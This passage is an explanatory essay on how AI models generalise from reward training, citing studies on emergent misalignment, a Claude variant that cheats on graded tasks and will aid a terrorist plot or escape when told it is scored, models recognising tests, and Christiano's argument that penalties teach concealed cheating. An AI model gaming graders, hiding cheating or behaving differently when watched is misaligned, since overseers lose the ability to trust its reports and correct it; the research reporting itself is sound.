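Some arguments about the dangers of AI concerned an agent that learns everything from reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the fear that such an agent would start with arbitrary goals, and that training on particular examples would create only "tiny islands" of good behaviour. Irpan was tired of stories about superhuman machines turning everything into paperclips, and thought everyday failures such as the tipped block were enough to make the point.

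Pretraining exposes a model to countless descriptions of kindness, fraud and promises, so later training can draw on these concepts without having to build them. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it also began to recommend theft and praise Hitler. The result was alarming, but some safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw reason for hope in it, because it suggested that narrow training in good behaviour might spread as widely. OpenAI's later study of beneficial traits is consistent with that hope.

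Habits learned from rewards do not always spread so far. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. It cheated inventively on graded tasks. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see. It still had human concepts of right and wrong, but they no longer controlled its behaviour when it believed it was being scored.

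More pretraining may reduce misalignment. Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognising tests, so part of the decline may come from models behaving better when they notice one. He also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed environments can teach models to optimise for scores.

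Developers have reduced the cheating they can see. Højmark and colleagues report that in July 2026 the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, is not reassured. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Training can penalise only the cheating that a grader detects, so a model that hides its cheating well earns the same reward as an honest one.
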